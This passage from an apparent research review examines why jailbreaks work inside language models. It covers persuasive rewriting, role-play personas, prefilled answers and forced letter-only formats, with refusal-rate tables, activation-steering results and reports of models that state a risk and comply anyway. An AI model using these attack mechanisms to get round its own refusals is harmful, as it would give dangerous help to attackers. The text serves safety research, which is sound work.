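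In Gemma-3-4B, the feature that refusals depended on most became 16% more active under the attack. Similarly, *HARC* found that automated rewriting made the harmfulness reading negative in Llama-3.1-8B while refusal stayed active. In contrast, *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) reports that six attacks, including PAIR and persuasion, all lowered the refusal reading, by up to 83%. It averaged over layers, while *HARC* used a single late layer, which may explain some of the disagreement.

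### A deceived model or a milder request

Swain and Dutta say that their rewritten prompts differ from the originals in framing but not in what they ask for. One of their examples makes this doubtful. The original prompt asked the model to fabricate a news story, and the rewritten one asked for a sensational article about a fictional health scare. A novelist might reasonably want the fictional article, so a safety feature that is less active on the rewritten prompt may be responding correctly to a milder request.

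A negative harmfulness reading on a successful jailbreak therefore has two possible explanations. The model may have misjudged a request that is still harmful, or the rewriting may have removed some of the harm and the reading may be right. To tell which, we would need to know whether the answer gives the attacker what they originally asked for. Zhao and colleagues' phrase matching can't establish this, because it counts even a vague and useless answer as compliance. Swain and Dutta used a language model to judge whether each response was harmful, and it agreed with two other judges on at least 93.6% of jailbreak labels. This is a better test, but a response can be harmful without containing what the attacker originally wanted.

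Llama Guard's failure on persuasive prompts is consistent with both explanations. *HARC* provides some evidence that the model misjudges the request. The model's activations moved strongly towards harm while it was writing its answers to the rewritten prompts, which would be surprising if the answers were innocent. The researchers measured this shift at the token where it peaked for each type of prompt, so the results may overstate how strongly the activations shift towards harm over the whole answer.

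In an intermediate case, a prompt can deceive a model by inventing an authority or a purpose. A bank clerk who believes a caller's false claim to be the account holder is deceived in the same way, but still knows that it is wrong to give a stranger the balance. Whether the prompt's request is harmful then depends on facts outside the prompt, which cannot be read from the model's activations.

### Why neither cause fits a misjudged request

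Competing objectives can explain why persuasive prompts work when the model still represents the request as harmful. The appeal gives the model another reason to help, and helpfulness outweighs safety. But when the harmfulness reading is negative, the model represents the request as harmless, so the two objectives don't conflict. If the request really were harmless, answering it would be consistent with safety training.

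Mismatched generalization doesn't obviously fit either, because persuasive prompts are in ordinary English, which safety training presumably covers better than anything else. The low harmfulness reading would be consistent with safety training that covered blunt requests but not persuasive ones. But every successful jailbreak exploits some gap in safety training, so a definition this broad would apply to all of them and wouldn't help predict which prompts will work.

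The distinction also affects what developers should do. If the model was never trained on harmful requests in persuasive language, adding examples to its training should help. If the prompt relies on a plausible lie, the same training would make the model less likely to accept that kind of claim, so it would refuse more people who make the claim truthfully.

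## Role-play and personas

A role-play jailbreak surrounds a harmful request with a persona, a setting and instructions for how to answer. Unlike persuasive rewriting, it leaves the request explicit, and the text it adds is ordinary language rather than an optimized suffix. It also uses an ability that developers want, since some train their models to play characters.

Wei and colleagues classify DAN, a widely shared persona jailbreak, as a case of competing objectives. DAN gives the model long instructions about the character and also asks for a fixed opening to the answer, much like the cheerful agreement in their own attack. If they are right, the model should still represent the request as harmful when it complies. Consistent with this, *HARC* found that DAN lowers the refusal reading and leaves the harmfulness reading intact. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang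 and Li, 2026) tests this pattern in the most detail.

### The same request with and without a frame

The researchers studied Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B, mostly with Qwen3's reasoning mode off. They took harmful requests from two public collections, HarmBench and AdvBench. For each request, they wrote a benign counterpart that kept the topic, grammatical form and type of output but dropped the harmful goal. They also wrote four role-play frames, each giving the model a professional role. They gave every model both versions of each request, without a frame and inside each of the four frames.

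The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused. The role-play figures are averages over the four frames.

| Model | AdvBench, plain | AdvBench, role-play | HarmBench, plain | HarmBench, role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.9 | 5.9 | 54.2 | 10.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7 | 4.2 | 41.0 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.5 | 5.7 | 49.5 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99.4 | 0.0 | 69.8 | 0.0 |

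Refusal rates started between 41.0% and 99.4% and fell to between 0% and 10.4%. Gemma's low starting rates are probably underestimates. For the three older models, the researchers detected refusals by matching phrases, and their rule counts a long answer as compliance if it contains enough procedural wording, even if it also apologizes. In a separate run on 257 AdvBench requests, with a language model judging the answers, Gemma refused 98.8% of the plain harmful requests.

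A model can fail to refuse without giving harmful help, and the separate run measured both refusals and harmful answers. Averaged over the three older models and both benchmarks, refusals fell from 78.0% to 4.4% and harmful answers rose from 13.9% to 80.2%. The remaining answers were neither refusals nor harmful, for example because they were off-topic or had too little detail to be useful.

Chowdhury and colleagues also divided each frame into three parts and tried every combination. A part that has little effect alone can have a large effect when the others are present.

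### Harmfulness retention and refusal transfer

Role-play can only undo a refusal that exists, so the researchers kept only the harmful requests that a model refused without role-play. They split these into requests that the model stopped refusing inside a role-play frame and requests that it still refused. For each group, they averaged the activations at one layer, separately over the tokens of the request and over the template markers that lead into the answer, which they call the assistant start.

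At each position they computed the difference between harmful and benign requests twice, once without the frame and once with it:

r = average(harmful, plain) − average(benign, plain)

δ = average(harmful, framed) − average(benign, framed)

They then measured how much of the plain difference survives inside the frame:

score = (δ · r) / (r · r)

This score is called harmfulness retention when measured at the request and refusal transfer when measured at the assistant start. A score near 1 means that harmful and benign requests differ as strongly inside the frame as outside it, along the same direction. A score near 0 means that little of that difference is left.

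Suppose r is (3, 4) at the request, so r · r = 25, and the difference inside the frame is (4, 2). Retention is then (4 × 3 + 2 × 4) / 25 = 0.8. At the assistant start, r would be a different vector, but this example uses (3, 4) again to keep the arithmetic simple. If the difference inside the frame is now (1.5, −0.5), transfer is (4.5 − 2) / 25 = 0.1. The score can fall because the difference gets shorter or because it turns away from r. Here it does both, since the difference is about 0.32 times as long as r and has a cosine similarity of about 0.32 with r. The score is the product of these two numbers.

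The next table shows the results on AdvBench, averaged over the frames and over the last quarter of each model's layers.

| Model | Retention, refusal lost | Transfer, refusal lost | Transfer, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.76 | 0.07 | – |

Qwen3 refused nothing inside any frame, so it has no cases where the refusal survived. In the other three models, when the refusal was lost, retention stayed at 0.75 to 0.80 while transfer fell to 0.09 to 0.14. Transfer was 0.26 to 0.30 where the refusal survived. HarmBench gave the same pattern with somewhat higher scores. Most of the loss was in length. On AdvBench, the difference at the assistant start kept only 17% to 29% of the length it had without a frame, while the difference at the request kept 88% to 99%.

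Chowdhury and colleagues call this pattern safety-relay attenuation. The "relay" is a proposed link that carries the distinction between harmful and benign from the request to the decision to refuse. Retention was about the same whether or not the model went on to refuse (0.80 and 0.83 in Llama, 0.80 and 0.74 in Gemma), so whatever determines refusal seems to come after the request.

The groups are very unequal in size. On AdvBench, Llama kept refusing 4 to 64 requests, depending on the frame, and stopped refusing 393 to 453. The researchers repeated the comparison with one shared r built from separate requests, and left out frames with fewer than 5, 10 or 20 surviving refusals. In every version of this check, transfer was still higher where the refusal survived.

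There doesn't appear to be a fixed level of transfer below which a model complies. The requests that Llama stopped refusing in one frame had an average transfer of 0.26. In two other frames, the requests that Llama still refused averaged only 0.20 and 0.15, though these groups have four and five requests.

### What could lower the transfer score

Zhao and colleagues scored each prompt against ordinary requests, while refusal transfer compares harmful and benign requests inside the same frame. If a frame pushed both away from refusal by the same amount, the difference between them would not change and transfer would be 1. A low score means that the two have become hard to tell apart just before the answer. It doesn't show whether the harmful requests came to resemble benign ones or the reverse.

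Some of the change may be on the benign side. When Llama answered benign requests inside one partial frame, the judge labelled 31% of the answers as harmful help and only 14% as useful. Chowdhury and colleagues can't tell whether the model drifted into unsafe content or the judge misread defensive material. Either way, a request inside a frame about threats is not a very clean example of a benign one.

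The choice of layers also matters because, in the last layers, the activation at the final marker largely determines the first word of the answer. The activations for two requests must therefore differ if the model is about to refuse one and answer the other, but they need not differ if it is about to answer both. Low transfer may thus partly reflect the model's compliance. Compliance can't fully explain the low transfer, because requests that models still refused inside a frame also kept only about 26% to 40% of the plain difference on average, depending on the model and benchmark.

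Retention is high partly because of the architecture. Part of each frame comes after the request and, as with suffixes, can't change the activations at the request's own tokens. Only the text before the request could have lowered retention.

In Llama and both Qwen models, the plain prompts included a standard system message that the framed prompts lacked, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of role-play. Gemma, whose template doesn't accept system messages, showed the same pattern. The separate run with a language model as judge kept the system message the same throughout, and the frames still removed nearly all refusals. The missing message is therefore unlikely to have caused the change in behaviour, but it makes the transfer scores for Llama and the Qwen models less certain.

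The other limitation is that nobody independent checked the benign counterparts. One in AdvBench was still harmful and another was garbled. Leaving out these two pairs changed the results of the later experiments by less than one percentage point, but that is little evidence of the quality of the others.

### Restoring refusal inside the frame

To test whether the activations at the assistant start affect the answer, the researchers tried to repair them. Without changing the prompt, they added a multiple of r − δ, the part of the difference that the frame had removed, to the activations of harmful requests inside the frame. In the toy example, r − δ is (3, 4) − (1.5, −0.5) = (1.5, 4.5).

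With the best setting for each frame, Llama refused every request on both benchmarks, and Gemma and Qwen2.5 refused between 71% and 100%. Qwen3 was less consistent. On AdvBench, the repair raised its refusal rate by 100 percentage points in one frame and by 0.2 in another.

These figures are optimistic, because the researchers built the repair vectors from the same requests they tested them on and reported the strongest result from many layers and strengths. They describe this step as exploratory. When δ is small, r − δ is close to r, the difference between harmful and benign requests at the template markers. Arditi and colleagues obtained their refusal direction in much the same way, and adding it made models refuse almost anything. The repair therefore confirms that adding a vector at these tokens can restore refusal, but not that the role-play frame worked by removing that same vector.

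A later, stricter experiment also measured side effects on benign requests. The researchers computed how one part of the frame shifts the average activation at the start of the assistant's turn, then subtracted that shift on 258 pairs of AdvBench requests that they hadn't used to compute the average. At least 230 of these pairs had appeared in earlier analyses, so they aren't entirely new data. The table gives the change in percentage points.

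| Model | Harmful answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmful requests | Refusals of benign requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −54.5 | +59.2 | +33.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −71.7 | +74.6 | +87.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −36.5 | +36.1 | +13.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | −13.2 | +13.9 | +0.3 |

The edit worked best in Gemma, but it also made the model refuse nearly every benign request. Qwen3 was the only model whose responses to benign requests were unaffected, but the edit also had little effect on its responses to harmful ones. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore present these edits as a way to find causes, not as a defence.

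Users lost somewhat less than the refusals suggest, because the answers to framed benign requests were already poor before the edit. In one frame, the judge rated 82% of the unedited Gemma's answers to benign requests as repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant, and 9% as useful. After the edit, Gemma refused all of these requests, but 43% of the refusals included useful alternatives.

### Looking for the route

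In Llama, the researchers also looked for the components responsible. They replaced the outputs of three attention heads in one layer with the outputs those heads gave when the same request came without one part of the frame. Harmful answers fell by 56.2 points, with an uncertainty range of 49.6 to 62.6, and refusals of benign requests rose by only 0.4 points. Replacing the outputs of random groups of other heads didn't reproduce the fall.

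This edit is so selective partly because, for a benign request, the replacement outputs come from another benign prompt, which the model would have answered anyway. The swap also worked much less well in reverse. Copying the three heads' outputs from the prompt with the missing part of the frame restored into the prompt without it raised harmful answers by 20.5 points, so the heads account for only some of that part's effect.

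A language model judge assigned all the labels in this experiment, and no human checked them. At least 145 of the 516 labels behind the 56.2-point fall would have to be wrong to cancel it, which seems unlikely unless the judge made a systematic error.

Finding influential heads does not yet identify the relay. Chowdhury and colleagues tested whether the heads respond to a particular kind of instruction, but the effect varied between wordings with the same meaning. For another part of the frame, they tested whether an influential MLP acts through a group of later heads. When they restored those heads to their original outputs, the MLP's effect didn't weaken. They conclude that the components influence refusal together, but don't claim a pathway between them. They also leave open whether any of these edits act through the difference that refusal transfer measures.

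The study therefore supports the claims that activations at the request still differ between harmful and benign requests, and that activations at the start of the assistant's turn affect the answer. The evidence for a relay between them is weaker. Nobody has traced how the information about harm normally gets from the request to the assistant's turn, or where a role-play frame interrupts it.

### Models that state the risk and comply

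Another kind of evidence comes from what models write. *Knowing-but-Doing* (Qin, Lian and colleagues, 2026) studied role-play jailbreaks. According to Chowdhury and colleagues' summary, models complied even when their generated reasoning acknowledged the safety risks. Qin and colleagues analyse this as moral disengagement, a term from psychology for how people set aside their own standards while doing something they would normally condemn. One familiar way is to place the responsibility on someone else, and in role-play that can be the character. The analogy describes the text that models produce. Showing that a similar process produces that text would require other evidence.

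This finding complements the retention scores. Retention is a difference between group averages, so it can't show that a model detected the harm in any one request, whereas a written acknowledgement belongs to a particular answer. But a model may add warnings routinely, as it adds disclaimers to medical advice, and then a warning would have little to do with whether the model complies.

*SEAM* (2026) found a similar gap outside role-play, in agents that operate a computer by reading its screens. Some tasks were harmful only because of a fact on one of the pages, and each had a harmless counterpart. When the researchers asked models about the same pages, the models flagged most of the harms they went on to carry out.

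The detailed results make that recognition look weaker. Without a reasoning step, the models said to stop on 62% to 73% of the harmful tasks, but also on 38% to 44% of their harmless counterparts. When they carried out harmful tasks without reasoning, they failed to mention the relevant fact in 98.8% of runs. With reasoning, agents did connect the fact to the action and still went ahead. So a model that can identify a harm when asked may not have made that judgment while acting, and the same could be true of a model playing a character.

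### Competing objectives or a missing link

The results fit the pattern expected of competing objectives, since the goal of playing a character convincingly can conflict with safety training. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues hypothesise that this conflict is fundamental for morally ambiguous or villainous characters. They built a benchmark with characters at four moral levels to test this. The title refers to models' failure to play villains, so safety training seems to override role-play in some cases.

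The frames in the safety-relay study are less clearly a contest of this kind. A professional who analyses threats isn't a villain, and a model could play that professional well while declining to give dangerous details. The role may work partly as a justification. That would make these frames more like persuasion, except that the difference between harmful and benign prompts at the request survives.

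The same readings also fit another explanation. Safety training may have taught models to refuse when they recognize harm in a plain request, but not when the request is part of a story or a professional role. The model would still recognize the harm in these contexts, perhaps because it learned to do so in pretraining, but this would not lead it to refuse. That would be a form of mismatched generalization with a high harmfulness reading. The same ambiguity affects other attacks that produce this pair of readings.

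On the rival reading, the role-play frame never triggers refusal, so nothing has to outweigh it. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) examined a different kind of model, Falcon-Mamba-7B, which processes text without attention. It found that a role-play frame adds a persona direction distinct from the refusal direction (their cosine similarity was −0.30). If the persona were simply overpowering an intact refusal, removing the persona direction should bring the refusal back, but the attack still succeeded 79.5% of the time. Strengthening the refusal direction alone cut the success rate to 38.0%, and combining this with removing the persona direction cut it to 17.5%.

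This favours a missing link as the explanation for that model, although removing one direction may not remove the whole persona. The same study also tested transformers, which use attention, as do all four models in the safety-relay study. In those transformers, the persona direction pointed towards refusal, so the result may not carry over.

*Unpredictable Safety* (2026) measured how often open-weight models correctly identified a harm as wrong and then gave guidance on it anyway. The rate varied by topic, from 4% for trafficking and 14% for elections to 53% for science fraud and 79% for surveillance. Training that tied refusal more firmly to some recognised harms than to others would produce such a wide range, while a single drive to be helpful that overrides safety would not obviously do so.

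But competing objectives can also explain the range if models weigh the seriousness of a harm against the objective of being helpful, since trafficking is worse than most science fraud. Surveillance also has lawful uses, so some of the 79% may reflect a judgment that the request was acceptable on balance.

Training could distinguish between the explanations better than readings can. Developers could train a model to refuse harmful requests inside a few role-play frames while still answering harmless ones, then test it on new frames. If the link was missing, refusal should spread to the new frames without much reducing the model's ability to play characters. If refusal and role-play compete, each gain in refusal should make the model worse at playing characters.

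## Prefilled answers and forced answer formats

In a prefilling attack, the attacker leaves the request unchanged and writes the first few words of the model's answer, usually a phrase of agreement, which the model then continues. Wei and colleagues' attack was similar, but they could only ask the model to begin with cheerful agreement. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, can insert the words directly because they control the text that the model continues. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested more than 20 versions of the attack. It worked consistently against all the major open-weight models of the time. Some reasoning models resisted generic versions but not those tailored to them.

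A forced answer format also controls how the answer starts, by telling the model to reply in a fixed form such as a single letter. Both techniques change the first few tokens of the answer, where models normally refuse.

### What a prefix cannot change

The prefilled words come after the request and the template markers. Like an adversarial suffix, they can't change the activations at the request, so the architecture guarantees that the harmfulness reading at the last instruction token stays the same. An experiment can show how high that reading is, but it would be a mistake to treat the lack of change as a finding.

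A prefilled answer also can't change the refusal reading at the post-instruction tokens, because it comes after them. An adversarial suffix comes before them and can lower that reading. So if a model refuses a plain request with both readings high, both stay high when an attacker prefills the answer and the model complies. The first guess matched each of the two proposed causes to a pair of readings, and prefilling produces neither pair. Whatever goes wrong happens during the answer, after the tokens where researchers take both readings.

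### Safety training that acts on the first few tokens

Wei and colleagues would call prefilling a case of competing objectives, because pretraining heavily favours continuing an answer over abruptly reversing it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) put more emphasis on a gap in safety training. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, they argue that safety training mostly changes a model's predictions for the first few tokens of its answer, which they call shallow safety alignment.

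Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with one of two stock refusal phrases in 96.1% of its answers to the 330 harmful instructions in HEx-PHI, a safety benchmark. Starting the answers of the model's base version, which has had no safety training, with refusal phrases cut its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The rate for the base version of Gemma 7B fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. A model trained only to predict text already tends not to follow a refusal with help, so safety training can make a model look safe just by changing how its answers begin.

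To see whether safety training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared the chat and base models' predictions at each token of a harmful answer, using the KL divergence:

D = Σ p_chat(w) × log [p_chat(w) / p_base(w)]

The sum runs over every possible next token w. Suppose there are only two, one that starts a refusal and one that starts a harmful answer. If the chat model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the base model gives them 0.1 and 0.9, D is about 1.76 with natural logarithms. If both models give the same probabilities, D is 0. For both Llama and Gemma, D was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. Once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model predicts the next word much as a model that was never trained to refuse would.

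The probability of a whole harmful answer is a product:

p(answer) = p(first token) × p(rest, given the first token)

Safety training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by lowering only the probability of its first token. If that probability is 0.001 and the probability of the rest given the first token is 0.9, the harmful answer has a probability of 0.0009. An attacker who supplies the first token raises this to 0.9. Qi and colleagues give two reasons why training doesn't correct the problem. People who write example answers don't normally begin to help with a crime and then refuse. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so training rarely gets to penalise what follows one.

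The researchers tested the account by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which a harmful answer switches to a refusal partway through. The table shows how often GPT-4 judged the original and fine-tuned models' answers harmful when the start of a harmful answer was prefilled.

| Harmful tokens prefilled | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
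| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

General helpfulness barely changed, with the win rate on AlpacaEval falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. The training also reduced the success rate of optimized suffixes on AdvBench from 65.6% to 19.0%, although none of the recovery examples was a suffix attack. This fits the idea that suffixes work partly by getting the model to start agreeing.

This favours mismatched generalization over competing objectives. If continuing fluently and refusing were in direct conflict, teaching the model to break off would probably harm its performance more. But the recovery examples contained harmful openings of up to 100 tokens, so the table includes no openings longer than those used in training. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested much longer openings on a version of Gemma 2 9B with this kind of training. After 500 harmful tokens,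 it refused only 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the benchmark, while the ordinary model almost never refused. So the model learned to recover from openings of roughly the lengths it had trained on, and did so less reliably when they were longer.

Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a chat model on harmful answers changes its predictions most at the first few tokens. This could explain why Zhao and colleagues saw harmfulness scores hardly move after similar fine-tuning, since training can change how a model begins its answers without changing what it computes about the request.

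### Bringing back the start of the turn

Zhang and colleagues found another way to recover refusals, which requires no training. They interrupted a harmful answer with the markers that open the assistant's turn and let the model continue. Claude Sonnet 4 refused fewer than 25% of AdvBench requests when the researchers prefilled 100 harmful tokens. With the markers inserted, it refused over 95%, even after 500 harmful tokens.

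They also trained probes on activations partway through harmful and harmless answers. Probes on the inserted markers were over 99.5% accurate in every model family they tried, and consistently better than probes on the last word of the answer. They call the markers "safety tokens" because they think training models to refuse at the start of a turn has concentrated information about harm in them. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that refusals drop when the markers are missing.

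By that point the model can attend to hundreds of tokens of harmful text as well as to the request, so high accuracy at the markers is little evidence of what it recognised before it started to answer. The return of refusals is more informative. An inserted marker puts the model back at the beginning of a turn, the one place where safety training taught it to refuse, and it then refuses despite the harmful text it has just written.

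Some developers may prefer that a model decide whether to refuse before it answers, instead of spreading that decision through the answer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment and reach an explicit decision before it responds. The difference from a model without this training is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards.

### A high harm score and no refusal

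*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, measured harm and refusal together while an attacker prefilled an answer, which none of the work above did. It used AdvBench requests, a short agreeing prefix and a harm probe that reads the last token before the answer and gives a score from 0 to 1. The table shows the four small models that Kwon studied most.

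| Model | Refused, plain | Refused, prefilled | Probe score, harmful requests answered | Probe score, harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 3% | 0.975 | 0.055 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98% | 5% | 0.981 | 0.048 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 63% | 0% | 0.958 | 0.044 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 100% | 0% | 0.907 | 0.122 |

Kwon detected refusals by matching phrases, but also read a sample of 50 prefilled answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B. Of the 48 that weren't refusals, 45 contained harmful content. The attack was weaker on two larger models, but it still cut the refusal rate from 98% to 24% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 15% in Phi-3-medium, which has 14 billion parameters.

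In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the requests that the model answered scored 0.975 and those it refused scored 0.966. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the model refused so few requests with the prefix that Kwon used the harmful requests without a prefix as the refused group. The two groups are therefore probably almost the same requests, and since the prefix can't change the probe's input, their scores had to be close.

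A weaker prefix gave a more useful test, because the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered the other 29. Kwon measured how well the probe score predicted this split with the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen refused request scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The probe's AUC was 0.63 at a middle layer and 0.72 at the best layer, while the length of the request and its number of alarming words did no better than chance. So how strongly the model registers harm has some influence on whether it refuses. The estimate is rough with only 70 requests, and topic or severity could explain part of the relationship.

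Kwon trained the probe on ordinary harmful and harmless requests, so it could be detecting refusal instead of harm. In a test of whether the probe was responding to vocabulary, harmless questions that the model often refused still scored low, which partly addresses this concern.

### Adding harm back during the answer

Kwon then tested whether a harm signal in the answer itself would cause a refusal. Adding the harm direction to the activations there, with the full prefix in place, made Qwen2.5-1.5B refuse 48% of harmful requests. Random directions of the same size produced refusals 14% of the time on average, though individual ones ranged from 0% to 60%. On new requests, the figures were 42% and 13%. The effect is real but partial, and measuring it required a good control. In an earlier version, replacing the model's whole activation at the start of the answer with the average for harmful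 requests made the model refuse every time. Substituting the average for harmless requests did the same, so the refusals came from disrupting the prefix.

The place where Kwon added the direction mattered a great deal. The test covered the prefix and the next 18 tokens.

| Where Kwon added the harm direction | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Whole stretch | 41% |
| First half | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
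| First position only | 9% |

The first half consists of the prefix and about seven tokens after it. When Kwon added the direction only to the words the model had written, and not to the prefix, refusals stayed at 3% or below. "First half" is therefore a slightly loose description, because the direction has to act on the attacker's words. The result still adds to Qi and colleagues' account, since a single opening position wasn't enough.

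A second vector worked better. Kwon took the average activation early in the answer when the model refuses, subtracted the average when it complies under the prefix, and added the difference back. Refusals rose to 74% on requests not used to build the vector, while a random vector of the same size produced none. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 12% to 18%. But the model is already writing a refusal when Kwon records the refusal average, so the vector may mostly reflect that the model is partway through an apology. Like the repair vectors in the role-play study, this vector can restore refusal, but that doesn't show what the attack removed.

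### Ordinary continuation or suppressed refusal

A prefix might work by suppressing a mechanism that would otherwise make the model refuse. Or the model might simply continue the text it is given, writing a guide because the prefix started one.

Kwon tested this by blocking attention to the prefix from the early words of the answer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, refusals rose from 3% to 24%, and the share of answers with harmful content fell from 51% to 18%. A control that removed the same amount of attention from other tokens left refusals at 1% and harmful content at 50%. Blocking attention to the prefix only later in the answer had no effect. These results alone could support either explanation, because blocking attention might have released a refusal that the prefix was suppressing.

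Kwon then repeated the experiment on the base model, which has no safety training and so no refusal to release.

| Model | Harmful content, prefix only | Attention to prefix blocked | Same amount of attention blocked elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, chat | 51% | 18% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base | 64% | 25% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 68% | 30% | 66% |

The base models depended on the prefix about as much as the chat model did. If the prefix worked mainly by suppressing refusal, blocking it should have made little difference to a model that doesn't refuse. The models' ordinary tendency to continue the text they are given explains all three rows. Safety training seems to determine what a model does when the prefix is blocked, with the chat model refusing and the base models producing worse text.

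The control doesn't rule out some suppression on top of this. Kwon found that in the chat model, 24% of the probability that the compliant continuation lost after the block moved to words that open a refusal, compared with 3% in the base model. That could be a suppressed refusal returning or a learned fallback, and Kwon says the measurement can't distinguish them. The block restored only a minority of refusals, so the prefix must also work in other ways. In the 7B chat model, the block reduced harmful content but didn't restore refusals.

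Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, argue that continuation and refusal do compete inside the model. They studied a related attack that places a prompt to continue after the end of the user's turn. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, they switched off influential attention heads one at a time, and called a head a safety head if the attack then worked more often and a continuation head if it worked less often. Strengthening three safety heads cut the attack's success on AdvBench from 16.0% to 4.4%, and strengthening three continuation heads raised it to 64.2%. The pattern held on two other benchmarks. These results are partly expected, since the heads were sorted by their effect on the attack. It would help to know whether the continuation heads do the same job in the base model, as Kwon's account predicts.

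Kwon found no comparable heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where switching off any one of the 336 attention heads left every refusal of a plain request in place. Both results can be right, because Deng and colleagues studied requests under attack, where a small change may be enough to alter the outcome.

### Many directions behind one decision

The weak prefix also let Kwon look for a direction that represents the decision to refuse or answer, since every request in that split was harmful and had the same prefix. The difference between the average activations for refused and answered requests was almost orthogonal to the harm direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.06. Over all layers and the first four positions of the answer, the best single direction predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.73, while a probe using the whole activation reached about 0.85. Adding the decision direction under the full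 prefix restored at most 7% of refusals.

In Qwen models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the full probe always beat the best single direction, by 0.06 to 0.12. At 7 billion, the probe scored 0.94 and the single direction 0.85. In SmolLM2, the full probe did no better than the single direction (0.81 versus 0.83). SmolLM2 also refuses the fewest plain requests, and Kwon suggests, without testing it, that a weaker refusal may need fewer dimensions.

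This is compatible with Arditi and colleagues' finding that a direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones and turns refusal on or off for nearly all of them. Kwon examines which harmful requests a model will still refuse once an attack has weakened refusal, and a direction can control a behaviour in general without predicting these borderline cases.

### Answering with one letter

Multiple-choice tests keep a model from opening with a refusal, even though nobody prefills its answer. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) found that 14 models broke safety policies more often when harmful requests were turned into multiple-choice questions with only harmful options. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of two models to find out why. They used WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 questions on hazardous knowledge in biology,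 chemistry and cybersecurity. Its questions are less extreme than most jailbreak material, and each has one correct option.

Researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B each question in two formats, once as an open question and once with four options and an instruction to reply with only a letter. Llama refused in about 10% of its answers to the open questions, and Qwen in about 1%. With the letter format, both models almost never refused, even on questions that Llama usually refused in the open format. Llama's letter answers to those questions were correct about as often as its letter answers to questions it never refused in the open format.

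The researchers then used a tuned lens to estimate, from the activation at each layer, the next word the model would predict if it stopped there. With the letter format, the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18 in Llama and between layers 22 and 25 in Qwen. With open questions, the probability of a word that starts a refusal rose gradually, starting at about layer 11 in Llama.

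The refusal reading also fell with the letter format. At layer 11 in Llama, activations for questions the model usually refused had a cosine similarity with the refusal direction of 0.11 to 0.12 when the questions were open-ended and about 0.035 with the letter format. The similarity was about 0.03 for harmless prompts and about 0.34 for plainly harmful ones. In Qwen the difference was much smaller and the samples were tiny. The Llama reading was taken at a template marker, and the format can change it because, unlike a prefix, the format is part of the prompt. The researchers didn't measure harmfulness separately, so it's unclear whether the model represented the hazard.

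Epifantsev and colleagues claim that choosing a letter competes with refusing, and that removing the attention heads that promote the letter lets refusal return, but their evidence is thin. When they removed the ten heads that contributed most to the answer letters in Llama, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65 and that of a refusal word rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. In Qwen, refusal didn't return. The Llama heads are in layers 24 to 31, so they can't have caused the low refusal reading at layer 11. The probabilities of all possible next words also have to add up to 1, so lowering those of the letters raises those of other words whether or not the heads were suppressing refusal. The control of removing random heads doesn't rule out this explanation, because it barely changed the letters' probabilities.

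Their test of the prompt's wording is more convincing. On questions Llama usually refused, it gave a refusal word a probability of about 0.5 when the prompt included the answer options but no instruction on how to reply. Adding an instruction to reply with a letter lowered this to about 0.05, in all three wordings they tried and in both the system prompt and the user's turn. Telling the model only that the question was multiple-choice had much less effect. Qwen behaved the same way.

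The options alone therefore don't explain the missing refusals. The instruction works much like Wei and colleagues' rules against the usual wording of a refusal, which they attributed to competing objectives, but it leaves even less room to refuse because the answer ends after one letter. Safety training may also have included too few exam questions for the models to learn to refuse in that format. Either way, a WMDP score measures what a model knows, not whether it would refuse the same question from a user who wants a full answer.

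## Disguised requests in code, wordplay and other languages

Wei and colleagues attributed jailbreaks in Base64 to mismatched generalization, and the same explanation could apply to puzzles, ciphers and languages that are rare in the safety data. If it holds, the harmfulness and refusal readings should both stay low on such a request, even though the model gives a relevant answer.

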